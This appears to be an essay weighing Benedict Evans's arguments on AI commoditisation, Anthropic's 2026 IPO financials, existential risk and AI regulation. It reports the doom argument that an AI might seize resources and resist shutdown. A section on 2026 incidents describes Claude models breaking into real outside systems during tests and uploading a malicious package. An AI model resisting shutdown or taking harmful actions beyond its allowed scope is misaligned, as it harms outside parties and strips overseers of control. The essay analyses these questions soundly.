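Evans's argument depends on competition driving prices down towards cost. Anthropic's filings for its 2026 share sale are the best evidence against him so far. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion between January and September 2026. The quarterly figures below also draw on *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) and, for revenue per dollar of computing cost, on the research firm Sacra. The first figure for revenue per dollar of computing cost is calculated from growth rates.

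| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per dollar of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | –$1.7bn | about $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6bn | +$0.97bn | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0bn | –$0.57bn | $1.72 |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss looks worse than it was because it included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity and $5 billion of short-term computing bought at well above the usual price. Leaving out the donations and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Prices were not collapsing, since price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned.

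The filings also contradict Evans's claim in July that the cost of training new models was far larger than revenue. Anthropic's operating expenses in the second quarter, including training, were $10.6 billion, a billion less than its revenue. Evans also wrote that reported gross margins of 40–50% on answering requests leave out training costs. PitchBook (2026) similarly estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44%.

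Evans can reply that margins during a shortage are weak evidence, because even a commodity like wheat is profitable when it is scarce. He expects a trillion dollars of new data centres to end this shortage. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody can properly test his thesis until then. Figures for revenue and cost per token would help, since the thesis implies that revenue per token will eventually fall faster than cost. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic publishes neither.

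They compare Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its planes whether or not it fills the seats. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, while its customers can leave at any time. About 11,900 large customers provide 74% of its revenue, and they have the most to gain from shopping around. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring. By September, several large companies, including Uber, Stripe and AT&T, were cutting their bills with open models and software that chooses a model for each request, according to Rangle.

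Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main threat to prices. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compared one from the Chinese company Alibaba with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two did equally well on selected benchmarks, but Alibaba's model cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Anthropic's. Sonnet 4.5 was about five months old by then, so this shows how fast the price of matching a months-old model falls. Whether that hurts the labs depends on how much work needs the newest models.

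Dubach thinks Evans understated commoditisation in his November 2025 deck. Evans has since moved closer to Dubach's position, writing in July that every dynamic he could see pointed to models becoming low-margin infrastructure. Others think Evans overstates commoditisation because only Anthropic and OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic alone, are at the frontier, but later results have undermined that objection. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's index in October, and Evans notes that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had also got back onto the leaderboards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on users' dislike of several of its models and on a strong new one from OpenAI. A lab can't count on keeping its lead if customers leave whenever a rival does better.

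A lab could still take a permanent lead if AI speeds up AI research enough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A three-month lead is worth much more to a lab that can make a year's ordinary progress in that time. But the other labs are trying to do the same, and the lead will grow only if the leader's research speeds up more than theirs. Evans says that something has to change for the labs to escape becoming infrastructure, and faster AI research is probably the most likely candidate.

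Investors are betting that Anthropic, at least, will escape low margins. It went public on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day valued at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At 30 times earnings, that valuation would require about $58 billion of profit a year, slightly more than TSMC makes. The shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

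## His doubts about AI doom and AI regulation

Some researchers fear that if AI speeds up AI research, it will lead to machines far more capable than people, which might kill everyone or permanently take control. They call this existential risk. Evans thinks nobody knows enough to say how likely it is, and he expects AI to become ordinary software instead. He argues this most fully in his May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*.

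### The argument of the essay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intellectual work people do. Evans points out that people have expected it before. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Each earlier wave of excitement ended in disappointment, and LLMs have now set off a new one. Some experts think AGI is close and others don't, but Evans says they would all agree that they don't know.

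Forecasts of AGI are intuitions, because nobody has a theory of general intelligence. We can't say exactly what it is or why people have more of it than dogs, and we don't know why LLMs work so well or how much better they can get. Evans argues that averaging these forecasts in a survey doesn't turn them into knowledge, any more than a survey of theologians would settle the nature of God.

He also thinks some people who worry about AGI assume their conclusion. He compares their reasoning to that of Anselm, the medieval theologian who argued that God must exist because existence is part of the idea of a perfect being. Evans says you can prove anything that way, but you won't persuade anyone. If you define AGI as a new life form that grows far cleverer with more computing power and can escape any control, then it is dangerous. A real AGI might be very fast but no more intelligent than a person,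 or no cleverer than a dog.

Evans's favourite comparison is with the Apollo programme. Its engineers had a theory of gravity and knew why rockets went up, so Isaac Newton could in principle have checked their calculations. With LLMs, he says, we can see the rocket going up, but "we don't know how far away the moon is".

Evans asks what anyone could do if the pessimists were right. The technology is public, the chips will get cheaper and "you can't ban mathematics", so he thinks somebody will eventually build AGI if it is possible. By default, he expects AI to become more software, as its earlier waves did, and to cause pain and scandals while life goes on.

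Evans concedes that AGI breaks no known law of physics, that LLMs do seem to be getting closer to it, and that many of the people who worry are sincere. He also concedes that a failed Apollo programme could not have ended humanity. He calls his conclusion only "the answer I prefer myself". In *World's Safest Museum*, Kocer reports that Evans has refused to discuss AGI in his annual presentation because he doesn't know what it can be. Dubach at first found Evans's refusal to settle such uncertainties frustrating, but came to think it intellectually honest.

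### What follows from not knowing

Evans is right that nobody has a theory of general intelligence, but this doesn't support his default assumption that AGI is far away. Without such a theory, we can't tell whether it is near or far. He himself warns that experts' past mistakes don't show they are wrong now and should only make us hesitate. The same goes for the earlier waves of AI.

A probability can be unknown without being small. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 20%, and you have no idea which. Giving the two equal weight puts the chance at about 10%, nearly all of it from the higher figure. Evans could reply that these numbers are invented, and that anyone can invent a disaster and demand precautions against it. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but not to assume that life will go on.

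Evans says in passing that meteorites could destroy mankind and yet "we're not really looking for them", but astronomers are looking. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and NASA announced in 2011 that it had. By 2025 astronomers had also found a little under half of those over 140 metres. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Nobody can calculate AI's path as astronomers can an asteroid's, but governments evidently will pay to look for an unlikely catastrophe. The equivalent for AI would be testing models for dangerous abilities.

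The line about mathematics is true of ideas, but frontier models also need huge data centres full of advanced chips, which governments can find and restrict. Evans accepts that chips are a constraint for now but expects the constraint to fade within a decade or so. He may be right, but a decade is a long time to work on controlling AI, and the danger would be greater if anyone could eventually build a dangerous AI at home.

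### The case for concern

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives the best-known argument for doom, and it doesn't define AGI as uncontrollable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow an AI more than they design it, adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training without knowing what it has come to want. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI's wants might differ just as strangely from what its makers intended. If it were also much cleverer than people, it would have reasons to take the resources they live on and to stop them switching it off. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

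The comparison with Anselm does not apply to this argument, which rests on claims about how training works. Those claims may be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the risks seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he calls it a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is "a carefully argued conclusion". The conclusion is carefully argued, but Yudkowsky and Soares need it to hold for machines that nobody has yet been able to study.

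Many researchers take the danger seriously without being sure of it. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Evans is right that the survey can't show whether 10% is the correct number, but it does show that the worry is common among people who know the field.

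His tone has nonetheless hardened. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Evans (2026) wrote in *12 April 2026* that the "crazy fringes" of the doomers were still around "even as everyone else concluded they're morons". This doesn't accurately describe what everyone else thinks about the risk, though the insult may be fair to people who throw petrol bombs.

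In the 2024 essay, Evans also suspected some companies of using fear to keep out competitors. Alexander replies that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander overstates the independence of Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until he quit to speak out. But Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, so money could bias people in either direction.

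### Putting people and models on one chart

Evans wrote in 2024 that we can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to show when one will reach the other. METR now does part of this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about nine months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years.

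So people can now measure the rocket's height, at least for software. They still don't know how far away the moon is, because nobody can say what time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. A model that fails half the time is also a poor substitute for a reliable employee.

Lockwood quotes Amodei's description of "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities and comments that people have reinterpreted scaling laws so that they still hold, as they did with Moore's law. The time horizons are better evidence than either remark, though that trend could stop.

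In February, the developer Matt Shumer argued in a viral blog post that everything had changed since the autumn and that change would now speed up. Evans told his readers to read it "not to agree, but to see the psychology". It reminded him of 1999, when people said the internet was going to change everything that afternoon. As an example of what models still got wrong, he said one could build a working website but then couldn't put the red box in the green box.

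Shumer was closer to the truth about speed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

This strengthens the objection that AI doesn't belong on a list with PCs and smartphones, which didn't do much of the research that improved them. Still, the pace of progress may not double again, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress also doesn't show that the resulting models will be hard to control.

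### The break-ins of 2026

Some evidence about control comes from tests that went wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

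Evans could reasonably call this another case of people making mistakes with software. Somebody configured the test badly, and the models were working on the task the testers had set. But the models encountered evidence that they were attacking a real company and continued, which ordinary software doesn't do. The incidents support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but they don't show that the models had secret long-term goals, on which the argument about extinction risk depends.

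### Regulating uses

Evans's views on regulation follow from his view that AI is software. *The problem of AI ethics* (March 2024) discusses the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of innocent people because its faulty accounting system showed money missing. Nobody thinks a regulator for SQL, a database language, would have solved this. Nobody called for a spreadsheet regulator either when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and turned out to have a spreadsheet with eight different balance sheets. Evans says regulating SQL or spreadsheets would be "the wrong level of abstraction", and that laws about "AI" have the same problem.

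Others made the same case against the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. Willison quotes Arthur Mensch, of the French AI lab Mistral, as saying that we ban malware, not the C programming language. Willison also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compared limits on the size of models to limits on the size of databases. The final Act bans or restricts particular uses, and it also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the largest. The argument about abstraction applies only to the rules on models.

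According to a summary reproduced by Bored Reading, Evans also asks how anyone can write laws for a technology that changes entirely every 18 months. Lawfare supports his point, noting that many American bills treat AI as static and uniform. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also starts from the mismatch in speed between AI and lawmaking, but he wants governments to move faster. Rules that require tests regulators can update would stay relevant longer than rules that describe today's models.

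In February Evans wrote that he "mostly" agrees with his former bosses, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, on AI policy, and declined to say more. The same month, he cautiously sided with the Pentagon after Anthropic tried to set conditions on the Pentagon's use of its models. He argued that no government can give a supplier a veto on policy. This fits his preference for regulating how AI is used, but it leaves open who would limit the government's own use.

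### Copyright and deepfakes

In "Generative AI and intellectual property" (2023), Evans separates several problems that people tend to treat as one. An app that sings in Taylor Swift's voice raises fairly familiar questions about who should get paid. Training raises harder ones, because a model doesn't depend on any particular book or distribute copies of it, and Evans compares one novel to a grain of dust in the Great Pyramid.

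The comparison explains why a single author has so little bargaining power, but it doesn't show that the labs owe authors nothing. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for the piracy rather than the training. But publishers have also begun to sell training data, and Evans noted early marketplaces where they license archives and fresh news to the labs.

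Evans doubts that anyone can stop the copying of styles and faces. When a Chinese video generator produced clips of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, he wrote "Toothpaste, meet tube." He is less resigned about sexual deepfakes. When the US State Department was reportedly planning a website to mirror content banned in Europe, he objected that this content included deepfake nudes, child abuse material and Holocaust denial. He seems happy for governments to ban some of what people make with AI, which doesn't require regulating the models.

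### Risks that come before any use

Regulating how AI is used works less well when a model is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants independent testers to check models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. Governments could block a model that failed, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Even blocking a model might come too late, since Claude broke into outside systems during tests.

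Evans's own account of Mythos supports this argument. Anthropic held the model back from general release in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. Evans said the company had a record of "apocalyptic and somewhat questionable statements" but that security people were giving this one much more credence. He described the model as a researcher who can check everything at once and remember all of it, which nobody would say about SQL.

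Amodei went further on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators in every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democracies and coordination with China. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him the same day, while Nvidia's chief executive had dissented two days earlier.

Sincerity doesn't make a plan good. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei means what he says but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators who earn a fifth as much as their neighbours at Anthropic will eventually apply for jobs there.

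Karpf's objection is a reason for governments to do the checking, and they have already begun to intervene. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Companies' internal controls have a poor record. OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when it fired Altman in November 2023, he was back within a week.
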